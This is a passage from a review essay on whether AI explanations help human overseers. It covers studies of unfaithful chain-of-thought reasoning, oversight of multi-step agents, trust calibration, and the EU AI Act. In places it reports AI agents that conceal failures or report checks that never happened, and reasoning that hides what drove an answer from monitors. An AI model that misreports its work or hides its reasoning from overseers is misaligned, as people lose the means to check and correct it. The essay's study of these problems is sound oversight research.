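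The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether applicant A is a better risk than applicant B, and yes again when asked whether B is a better risk than A, with a sensible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the model's answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

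### Reasoning that the model needs

Imperfect reasoning text can still be useful. Young describes a less demanding standard, under which the text only has to correlate with behaviour an overseer cares about, even if it doesn't mirror the computation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 blog post in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a chain of thought may be highly informative even if it is "unfaithful".

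This argument is most convincing when the model can't do the task without writing out the steps. A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is C" without any working, so the text may show no sign of the hint. But if the hint were a formula that the model had to apply to a dozen figures, and it couldn't do the whole calculation at once, it would have to write out some of the intermediate results.

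Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answers changed. The effect varied substantially from task to task. If a model gives the same answer after researchers corrupt its reasoning, the reasoning probably had little influence on the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors and measures their effect, and it links the influence of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task. A more capable model might therefore need fewer written steps for the same loan application, which would leave the loan officer with less evidence. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's stated reasoning had become harder to monitor.

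Another approach is to design the system so that the answer depends on the text. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates the question into a short computer program, and running the program produces the answer. A bank could use this method to apply a rule about debt and income, and the officer could read the program. She would still have to check that it expressed the right rule, and the method doesn't work for judgements that nobody can write as a program.

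For most decisions, stated reasoning is more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. If the reasoning mentions the manager's note, the officer has good reason to ask what a manager's wishes have to do with repayment, but if the note goes unmentioned, she has learned very little about whether it affected the recommendation.

### Catching errors with a fluent explanation

An officer might catch more errors with the model's explanation than without it, even if the explanation is unfaithful. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with university students. Two of the experiments used Raven's matrices, puzzles in which a person works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and chooses the missing piece from eight options.

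In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, by contrast, barely changed when they saw the answer but rose significantly after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

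The second experiment assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. One group worked without the AI, and each of the others saw the AI's answer either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability the AI gave each option. Each student solved ten puzzles, chosen so that the AI got four of them wrong. Students who saw the written explanation corrected the AI's wrong answers in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probabilities.

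This result is weaker evidence against fluent explanations than it appears. Each percentage is based on 80 chances to correct the AI (twenty students with four AI errors each), so the two correspond to about 13 and 30 corrections. The differences among the four groups with AI help were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in eighteen. The written explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from a different system, a network trained specifically on these puzzles, whose errors may have been easier to correct. The measure also counts only students who found the right answer among eight, so it excludes those who rightly distrusted the AI but chose another wrong option.

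Final accuracy, inferred from the published figures, was 57.0% with the written explanation and 60.5% with the probabilities, which is again not a significant difference. The experiment gives some reason to suspect that a fluent explanation can hide errors in visual puzzles, but it doesn't establish that a probability alone is better. The comparison is worth repeating with the same model in both groups.

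The results of the third experiment suggest the opposite. Eighty students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test alongside answers from ChatGPT-5, four of which were again wrong. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment.

| What students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
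| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with the language model's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and they were the only group more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. They also corrected the most errors, but the statistical significance of that result is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, which may be a mistake.

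Cohen and colleagues suggest that written arguments suit verbal questions. This fits Fok and Weld's account of checkable explanations, because a student can compare each step of the argument with the passage but has to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. The model's probabilities were also a poor warning of errors here, since it was often nearly certain of its wrong answers. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, however, explanations of wrong answers to law school questions made people less accurate, so explanations don't always help with verbal tasks. Even in the best group, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

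### Showing the evidence

A system can also show people the evidence for its answer instead of an argument for it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a study of 162 members of the public. Each participant checked 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

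The researchers' averages also make it possible to work out roughly how many errors each group caught. If $A$ is the share of answers that people accepted and $C$ is the share they judged correctly, the share of wrong answers that they accepted is

$$b = \frac{A - C + 0.3}{0.6}$$

and the share of errors caught is $1 - b$.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
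| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Errors caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The explanation saved the most time, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw it missed more than half of the errors, significantly more than either of the other groups. They made up for this by accepting nearly all of the right answers, as the officers at the imaginary bank did. The harm was mostly in answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to the animal.

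The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told the language model to justify whatever answer it received, including the false ones they had planted, but they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. It was not unreasonable for participants to trust what they thought was an independent check, but they were mostly reading a defence of the answer. The group with explanations couldn't open the article either. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a one-sided explanation replaces the evidence rather than accompanying it.

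In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that accompanied the evidence. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone could click to open two documents. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of why the AI was or wasn't certain, and the rest saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

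Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's wrong verdicts. People used them 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. But people given an explanation read less. Of those without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% and 55% in the two groups that had one.

The two experiments suggest that an explanation does less harm when people also have the evidence. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants found errors by noticing that the explanation didn't match the documents. But the comparison is indirect, because everyone in the second experiment had the evidence, and "do more research" is an easier choice than declaring an answer wrong. Putting the documents on the same screen may also have mattered. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only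 10% to 28% of people clicked an AI's links to its sources.

A bank could display the relevant lines of a payslip beside the model's claim about the applicant's income. This would help the loan officer verify what the file contains, but not whether the applicant will repay.

An overseer could also question the model, which she can't do with a list of SHAP values. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. People who accepted more of it tended to skip the task instructions and copy whole sections of the chatbot's text. Some of them hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the false information. These correlations don't show that questioning the chatbot made people more likely to accept misinformation,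 but they suggest that asking the same system again is a poor substitute for checking its answers against another source.

### Agents that take many steps

The overseer has more to check when the system acts as well as advises. An *AI agent* uses a language model to carry out a series of steps, such as searching records, running programs and sending messages. A bank's agent might take 40 steps to query a credit register, read six months of statements, email the employer and draft the decision. Checking each step for 30 seconds would take the officer 20 minutes. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being right, about a third of the files would contain at least one mistake.

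Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people can't follow the record of an AI agent's work well enough to oversee it. The record contains the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it used, the instructions it gave them and its exchanges with other programs. It grows faster than anyone can read it, and parts of it may change or disappear. Even finding out why the agent chose a particular tool can be impossible in practice. The agent also keeps asking for permission, and people who approve one request after another stop reading the requests closely.

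People then resort to shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The agent's report may be no more reliable, since agents sometimes conceal failures. The officer might read that the agent confirmed the applicant's job, although the log contains no reply from the employer.

Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and fuller logs are necessary but not enough, because a tired overseer is less able to use them. They also worry about a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour summaries that are easy to approve over ones that are easy to check.

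They propose that developers change what the agent asks of people and that organisations change the working conditions of overseers:

- The overseer records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and the software requires explicit verification before consequential actions.
- The agent works within fixed limits, so it needs approval only for decisions that require human judgement. It presents related changes together, and software checks whatever doesn't need a person.
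- The organisation plants known errors to see whether overseers catch them, and watches for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same.
- Overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. They don't benefit from approving the agent's output or have targets that reward speed.

This is a position paper, and Mitchell and colleagues haven't tested the proposals together. Evidence from other settings supports some of them. In the experiments on cognitive forcing, for example, people relied less on wrong advice but disliked the designs that helped them most. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring how people review is also workplace surveillance. A manager could use the data to judge staff instead of helping them.

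Grouping approvals reduces interruptions, but an early mistake can affect every later step before anyone sees it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, cites earlier research in which people preferred, for this reason, to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the final result. How closely the practitioners watched agents depended on the risk, task complexity, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Asked what they would pay more attention to in future, they named things such as the resources an agent had accessed and its audit logs.

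Logs like these also make it possible to compare an agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions, which is one of Mitchell and colleagues' more practical suggestions. An auditor could do this for a sample of finished loan files and find the unanswered email to the employer without knowing why the agent reported a confirmation.

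## Whether transparency produces trust

DARPA's explainable AI programme aimed to help people trust AI systems "appropriately", as Atf and Lewis (2025) recount in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* The word "appropriately" matters because an explanation that increases the loan officer's trust will spare her needless checks if the system is reliable, but will lead her to miss errors she might otherwise have caught if it isn't. The fourth premise of the argument for explanations is that the resulting trust follows the system's reliability, but many studies test only whether trust goes up.

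### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose the officer rates her trust in the system at six out of seven and accepts 95 of its 100 recommendations, and that 70 of the 100 are right. The rating measures her trust, and the 95 acceptances measure her reliance. The 70 right recommendations are evidence of the system's *trustworthiness*, meaning the qualities that make it deserve trust. She has accepted at least 25 wrong recommendations, which nobody could tell from her rating or her acceptance rate alone.

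*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a paper on trust questionnaires, uses *calibrated trust* to mean trust that matches a system's trustworthiness. Too much trust leads to overreliance, while too little leads people to ignore good advice.

Researchers often confuse trust with trustworthiness. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of 43 papers from two conferences on AI and ethics, criticises a "problematic conflation" of measuring one with measuring the other. Of those papers, 21 mentioned transparency as an aspect of trustworthiness and only three mentioned reliability.

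Studies of reliance have a similar problem. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and kept 22 papers from 729 results. They excluded most of the rest for a mixture of reasons, so the figures don't show how often researchers confuse reliance with appropriate reliance. But they excluded several because those papers measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched to its answer. Agreement alone can't show whether reliance is appropriate, because an officer who accepts everything would score 100%.

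Researchers can give the same scale different names. Warren and colleagues gave participants in their fact-checking study a standard questionnaire and called the result trust. Sun reports the same correlations but calls the measure "subjective reliance", although the questionnaire measures what people believe and intend rather than what they do.

The distinction between trust and reliance matters because the two aren't closely related. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation and found a quite low average correlation between people's trust in a system and their dependence on it. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. A bank that used questionnaires could therefore overestimate how much its officers had changed their decisions in response to a better system.

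### The correlation between explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 of the 1,305 studies their searches found to estimate how strongly the explainability of AI systems correlates with people's trust in them. The correlation was 0.196 (also given as 0.194 in their text), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. They call this "moderate" in the abstract, but it is weak by the scale in their results section, where anything from 0.1 to 0.3 counts as weak.

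The correlation between explainability and trust is about 0.2, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. If both follow bell curves, about 56% of cases with above-average explainability would also have above-average trust, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The average also conceals large differences. Atf and Lewis report an $I^2$ of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. Their estimate of the variance of the true correlations is 0.009, so most of these should fall within

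$$0.196 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.009} \approx 0.01 \text{ to } 0.38$$

In some settings, then, explainability is almost uncorrelated with trust, while in others the correlation is about twice the average. Atf and Lewis did not analyse why it varies. They included 30 studies of methods such as SHAP and LIME and 25 of inherently interpretable models, but did not report a separate correlation for either group.

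The correlation also does not show that explanations cause trust. People who already trust a system may be more likely to call its reasons clear, and a well-made product may be rated highly for both trust and clarity. Trust can also have other sources. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a digital tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations made little difference to their trust. They trusted the tool largely because they believed that researchers had built it, rather than a company seeking profit.

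If explanations did account for the whole correlation of 0.196, it would correspond to a gap in trust of about 0.40 standard deviations in an experiment with two equal groups. Haag found that explanations improved accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations over AI recommendations alone. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different collections of studies, but it suggests that explanations could affect people's trust in a system more than the quality of their decisions.

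### What changed clinicians' trust

Medicine again provides some evidence about qualified overseers, though not much. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) screened 778 articles and found ten suitable studies. Explanations increased trust in five of them and could either increase or decrease it in two. Two found no effect, and one reached no conclusion. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

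The positive results are weaker when examined individually. The largest study surveyed 295 doctors in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it, but this doesn't establish whether the trust or the perceived explainability came first. In another study, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed, but these were their own judgments of the change, not measurements of trust before and after.

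The results differed mainly with how clear and how complex the explanations were. Trust tended to rise when explanations were clear, short and relevant to clinical practice, and complex or contradictory explanations could undermine it. Agreement with the clinician's own view also mattered, but the evidence for this comes from interviews. Some doctors and pharmacists looked at an explanation only to confirm what they had already decided, and others skipped explanations that seemed redundant or slowed them down.

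A doctor may be right to lose trust in a system that contradicts itself. But she most needs to be suspicious when a wrong recommendation comes with a short, clear explanation that agrees with her first guess. In a study of chemotherapy prescriptions with 41 practitioners, participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify the incorrect ones. Similarly, in the first melanoma study, explanations increased dermatologists' trust without significantly improving their accuracy.

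Explanations can also help without changing trust. In one study that found no effect on trust, doctors without specialist training in radiology diagnosed X-rays more accurately when the AI's advice came with marks on the image, although their confidence in their diagnoses hardly changed. That advice was correct, so the result doesn't show how the marks would affect doctors when the advice is wrong.

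Trust can affect whether people check at all. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants who trusted the AI more used its explanations more often (correlation 0.26) and the underlying documents less often (−0.29). These correlations are small, and the influence probably runs both ways. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", while another, whom Sun quotes, trusted the AI less if its verdict contradicted the evidence. Still, if a bank raised its officers' trust without improving its model, they might check fewer payslips.

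### Explanations that hide the reason for distrust

A good explanation of a bad system should lower trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation could raise it instead. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students most often chose race and gender as facts to leave out, and previous jail time and failures to appear in court as facts to include.

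The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that the students wanted. They made three explanations of it, each a set of if-then rules that reproduced nearly all of the model's predictions. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment, and each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations. The researchers asked the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

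| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own rules | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of them | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the approved facts | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students judged the same model, so its trustworthiness can't explain why trust ranged from 9.1% to 88%. The researchers had even warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

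The misleading explanations could be so accurate because other facts in the file can stand in for race and gender. Suppose a bank refuses everyone of one nationality and approves everyone else, in a city where all the people of that nationality, and nobody else, live in one district. The rule "refuse applicants from that district" would match all the bank's decisions without mentioning nationality. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even when it agrees with the model perfectly. The dishonest provider in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* had to tamper with the model, but here a provider only has to choose the most reassuring of several accurate explanations.

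Each group in the experiment had only about ten students, who answered a question about deployment instead of deciding any cases. They objected to the model mainly because it used race and gender, not because it was inaccurate. Its predictions were correct for 83% of defendants it hadn't seen in training. So the experiment tests whether people's trust depends on a model's real reasons, which are only one part of its trustworthiness.

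It also contains the best evidence here that explanations can lower trust when they should. The explanation that mentioned race and gender led to almost as much distrust as the model's own rules did. In a follow-up, six other students could explore different explanations, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result supports Huang and Grote's proposal to let people ask their own questions.

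### The cost of too little trust

Distrusting a system by default can also lead to errors. If the officer gets 75 of every 100 applicants right and a system gets 90 right, the bank makes 15 more wrong decisions by ignoring the system. Similarly, radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment rejected more of the AI's correct predictions when they had no heatmaps.

People seem prone to underestimating automation in general. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research in which people underestimated how reliable an imperfect aid was, possibly because they had expected it to be flawless. But it also cites a threshold of about 70 to 75% reliability, below which an aid may be worse than none. An explanation that overcomes people's reluctance to use an aid can therefore help or harm, depending on how reliable the aid is.

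*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites several studies in which transparency helped users match their trust to a system's reliability. It adds that people's trust may not predict whether they detect the system's failures.

A system could also show explanations selectively. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that supporting explanations work best when a user's trust is low, because they would then stop people from rejecting good advice without an equal increase in overreliance. The software would have to estimate the officer's trust as she works and avoid reassuring her when she has good reason to be doubtful.

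### Measuring whether trust follows reliability

A questionnaire can't show whether trust is deserved unless the system's trustworthiness also varies. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes a test in three steps:

1. Measure people's trust in the system.
2. Make the system really better or worse, for instance by handicapping it or improving its predictions.
3. Measure their trust again.

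The more trust changes with the system, the more of it is *warranted*, meaning that the system's trustworthiness causes it. To find out what explanations contribute, a researcher would also need groups who go through the same steps without them. If $T$ is average trust, the contribution of the explanations is

$$\bigl(T_{\text{good, explained}} - T_{\text{bad, explained}}\bigr) - \bigl(T_{\text{good, unexplained}} - T_{\text{bad, unexplained}}\bigr)$$

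Here are some invented ratings out of seven for a good model and a faulty one:

| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Revealing explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good model | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Faulty model | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Average trust | 4.25 | 5.25 | 4.25 |
| Gap between the models | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The reassuring explanation raises trust in both models by a full point, so it would count as a success in a study of average trust, although people distinguish the models no better than before. The revealing explanation triples the gap in trust between the models, but the same study would find no effect because it measures only the average. A finding that explanations did or did not raise trust therefore provides almost no information about premise 4.

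People's trust in an automated aid may be slow to follow changes in its reliability, even when they can see how well they are doing. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received immediate feedback on their performance while the aid's reliability changed. The aid's initial reliability affected their trust, but their trust didn't follow the later changes. After a bank updates its model, its officers may still trust the new version as much as they trusted the old one.

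An officer can trust the system as much as its accuracy warrants and still not know which of its recommendations are wrong. To test whether she can identify them, researchers need to measure her reliance case by case, for example by taking the share of right recommendations she accepts minus the share of wrong ones she accepts. At the imaginary bank where explanations raised accuracy, this difference fell from 35 percentage points to 30.

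Raees and Papangelis recommend measures that also record the person's own answer before she sees the AI's, as in the experiment with bird photographs. In the 22 papers they summarize, forcing people to think before relying on the AI improved appropriate reliance, while explanations based on features or examples had no effect on it. Only a few studies support each of these findings, and 20 of the 22 papers used non-expert participants.

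## Whether explanations should be required

A regulator could require explanations even while accepting that they do little to help overseers catch errors. Applicants and anyone who later has to correct a mistake also have an interest in the reasons for a decision. Some philosophers oppose a requirement because they think a bank or hospital needs no explanation from a system that is accurate enough. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reviews the dispute and defends a limited requirement.

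### The argument from accuracy

The opponents that Buijsman discusses make different points, which fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. An organisation may use any procedure that gets enough decisions right.
2. A more accurate AI system leads to more right decisions.
3. Requiring explanations would push organisations towards less accurate systems.
4. People can get the other benefits of explanations, such as protection from discrimination, in other ways.

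Durán and Jongsma (2021) support the first premise with a theory they call computational reliabilism. On this theory, a doctor is justified in believing that a dose of chemotherapy is right because the system that recommended it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if she doesn't know how it arrived at the dose. They say the theory "makes no attempts to solve" opacity. Reliability requires more than a good test score. A program that identified criminals from photographs of faces might do well on a test, but it wouldn't count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure is no guide to criminality.

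Buijsman compares this view with the philosopher John Rawls's account of trials, in which a procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. A particular verdict can then be justified even if it is wrong. The position is coherent, but it leaves an overseer with very little to do, because if the system's reliability is her only reason for accepting a recommendation, she has the same reason for accepting all of them.

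London (2019) sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard of explanation than people, since doctors have often used treatments successfully without knowing why they worked, and people explain their own decisions imperfectly. A hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain may expose patients to missed diagnoses or needless tests. If an opaque system finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 85, the explanations would have to be worth missing five more cancers in every 100.

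The comparison with medical treatments supports judging AI systems by patient outcomes more than by accuracy scores. Researchers test a treatment by what happens to the patients who receive it, whereas an accuracy score measures an AI system's output before any doctor has acted on it. The Swedish breast screening trial followed the patients, so its results are a much better substitute for an explanation than a high score on old scans. The five missed cancers may also be avoidable. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and Rudin argues that readable models often match opaque ones on tables of meaningful facts. London's argument is therefore strongest for images, where neural networks have a clear advantage.

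Krishnan (2020) defends the fourth premise. She argues that to detect discrimination, an organisation needs to know how outcomes differ between groups, not how the model works, and that developers can correct these differences without explaining the model. Comparing approval rates by nationality would immediately reveal discrimination by the invented bank, whose nationality rule could pass for a rule about a district. But this comparison requires data on many decisions, and it can't show whether a particular applicant was refused because of her nationality.

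### What applicants and patients are owed

Supporters of a requirement often reject the first premise, that getting enough decisions right is all that matters. Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their own interests when an institution makes decisions about them. They need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan, and the reasons afterwards so that they can challenge mistakes and unfairness. An applicant who knows only that the computer refused her can't challenge the reason, and won't know to pay off the debts that were the obstacle before she applies again.

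Lazar (2024) makes the political argument that AI systems create and strengthen power over people, and that in a democracy those who hold power owe an account of how they use it. On this view, even a system that produced the best possible outcomes would lack legitimacy if nobody explained its decisions. If two banks approved exactly the same people but only one gave reasons, London's argument would give no grounds for preferring either bank, while Vredenburgh and Lazar would think the one that gave reasons treated its applicants better.

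That seems right when giving reasons has no drawbacks. It is harder to say how many more wrong decisions would be acceptable in exchange for reasons, and the answer probably differs between a loan and a cancer diagnosis. These arguments concern the person affected, so they would still apply if explanations never helped an overseer catch an error. But they depend on the explanations being faithful, because an applicant who plans around a false reason may be worse off than one who received no reason.

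Institutions can meet some of these demands without explaining the model. Buijsman describes proposals for publishing a system's goals, the quantity it optimises, its performance and biases, and how well human oversight works. A citizen could use this information to object to the whole system, but she would still struggle to challenge a decision to refuse her, since a system that is acceptable overall can make a mistake in her case.

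### Accurate systems and worse decisions

Buijsman himself disputes the second premise, that a more accurate system leads to more right decisions. He accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but points out that in high-stakes work a person usually decides how to act on the system's output.

In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate. They also spent less time and clicked less often, which suggests that they had stopped checking. Experience helped recruiters who had the less accurate AI, but among those with the more accurate one, experienced recruiters did worse than others, apparently because they were more inclined to think for themselves.

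People can also ignore good advice. In a 2023 study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Buijsman reports that the AI was 86% accurate, but participants were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If people had switched in 28% of disagreements without being able to tell good advice from bad, an 86% accurate AI should have raised their accuracy to about 64%, assuming its errors were unrelated to theirs. To reach only 53.9%, they would have had to switch mainly when the AI was wrong. The AI may have been less accurate on the reviews that participants saw. The study is good evidence that people resist advice, but the small drop in accuracy shouldn't carry much weight.

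Telling people how accurate a system is doesn't solve the problem. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when they believed it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when they believed it was 60% accurate. Training can make things worse. Among 758 management consultants, those who used GPT-4 on business problems it handled badly did 23% worse than colleagues without it. The drop was 29% for those who had a short training session on using the model and 16% for those who hadn't.

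This evidence gives reason to doubt that accurate systems lead to good decisions, but it doesn't yet support explanations. Someone who cares only about outcomes could conclude that the AI should decide alone. If the hotel-review system was 86% accurate, the bank's equivalent system would do much better without an officer overruling it.

Buijsman replies that a decision procedure also has to improve over time. An applicant who accepts the facts in her file but disputes how the bank weighed them needs to know the reasoning before she can argue against it. Developers need to know why a system failed so they can prevent the next failure. They can sometimes guess the cause, as when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but most faults are less obvious. He admits that hopes of targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because developers can often do little besides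 retrain the system on different data.

Another objection to his view is that explanations barely improved decisions in many experiments. He points out that in several of them, people couldn't predict the system's outputs any better after seeing the explanations. Those explanations didn't help people understand the system, so the experiments are weak evidence about what real understanding would do. This is a fair criticism of those studies, but it doesn't apply to all the evidence. In the experiment on New York apartment prices, people with the clear two-feature model did predict its outputs better, but people who could see a model's coefficients were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

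Buijsman's positive evidence comes mostly from explanations that make an answer easier to check, such as the routes through mazes. He also cites a 2024 study by Spatola, in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who received only answers relied on it more than those who also received explanations, and they kept relying on it after its answers got worse. This evidence supports requiring checkable explanations where possible, but not a general requirement to attach SHAP values to a credit score.

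### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman accepts that nobody can yet explain opaque systems properly, so a strict requirement to explain them would rule them out of high-stakes work. He proposes requiring organisations to explain the final decision, whether or not they can explain the model. They would then have good reason to avoid setups in which a person checks an output that is more or less the decision itself, such as "approve" or "pneumonia". He describes three other roles for AI.

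One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses for doctors to consider and tests that would reduce their uncertainty, rather than estimating whether the patient has sepsis. The doctors then base the diagnosis on test results they know how to interpret, and they can explain it without mentioning the AI. They could still rely on the system too much and miss the right hypothesis if it left it out, so this approach works only if they remain able to choose tests themselves.

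In a Swedish study of breast screening, an AI system replaced one of the usual two radiologists. The AI and the remaining radiologist each examined every mammogram without seeing the other's judgement, and if either suspected cancer, the woman went for further tests. Doctors could explain the eventual diagnosis. But a woman whom only the AI had flagged could not have learned much about why she had to come back, and Buijsman recognises that false alarms do harm.

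The last example is a health insurer whose system scores claims and automatically pays those above a threshold. Employees assess the rest as complicated cases, without seeing any AI output, and approve a sizeable share. Everyone whose claim is rejected can therefore talk to a person who examined it and had reasons for rejecting it.

The loan officer's bank could copy the insurer by approving the highest scores automatically and sending her the other files without a score. She could then explain each refusal in her own words. This would remove the temptation to defer to the system, although she would know that it hadn't approved these applicants. But she would lose the system's help with the difficult cases, where it might be more accurate than she is. Automatic approval is also riskier for loans, because a mistaken approval harms a borrower who can't repay, and a patient isn't harmed when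 an insurer pays too readily.

Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite all these problems, there is no outcome-based argument against using it. The dispute then depends on what organisations owe the people affected and on measurements of how well people make decisions with these systems.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires both human oversight and explanations, but for different people. It bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems. These include the systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

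Article 14 deals with overseers. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official text, under which developers must design high-risk systems so that "they can be effectively overseen by natural persons". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseer to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the law calls automation bias;
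- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available";
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Nothing in this list expressly requires an explanation of each recommendation. The duty to make correct interpretation possible comes closest, but SHAP values are only one tool that might satisfy it, and a confidence score might also be enough.

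The clause on automation bias is unusual in naming a psychological weakness, but being aware of the bias does little to prevent it. Physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's bad advice in the trial that Sánchez describes. It is also hard to test whether someone is aware enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that there are no clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise their own automation bias.

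The organisation that uses the system is also responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support under Article 26(2), according to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the Act. It has a separate duty to support its staff's AI literacy. Amendments from July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, limit this duty, so organisations must take measures to develop AI literacy but don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

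Article 14's most concrete requirement covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. The verifiers can check the identification without any explanation of how the system reached it.

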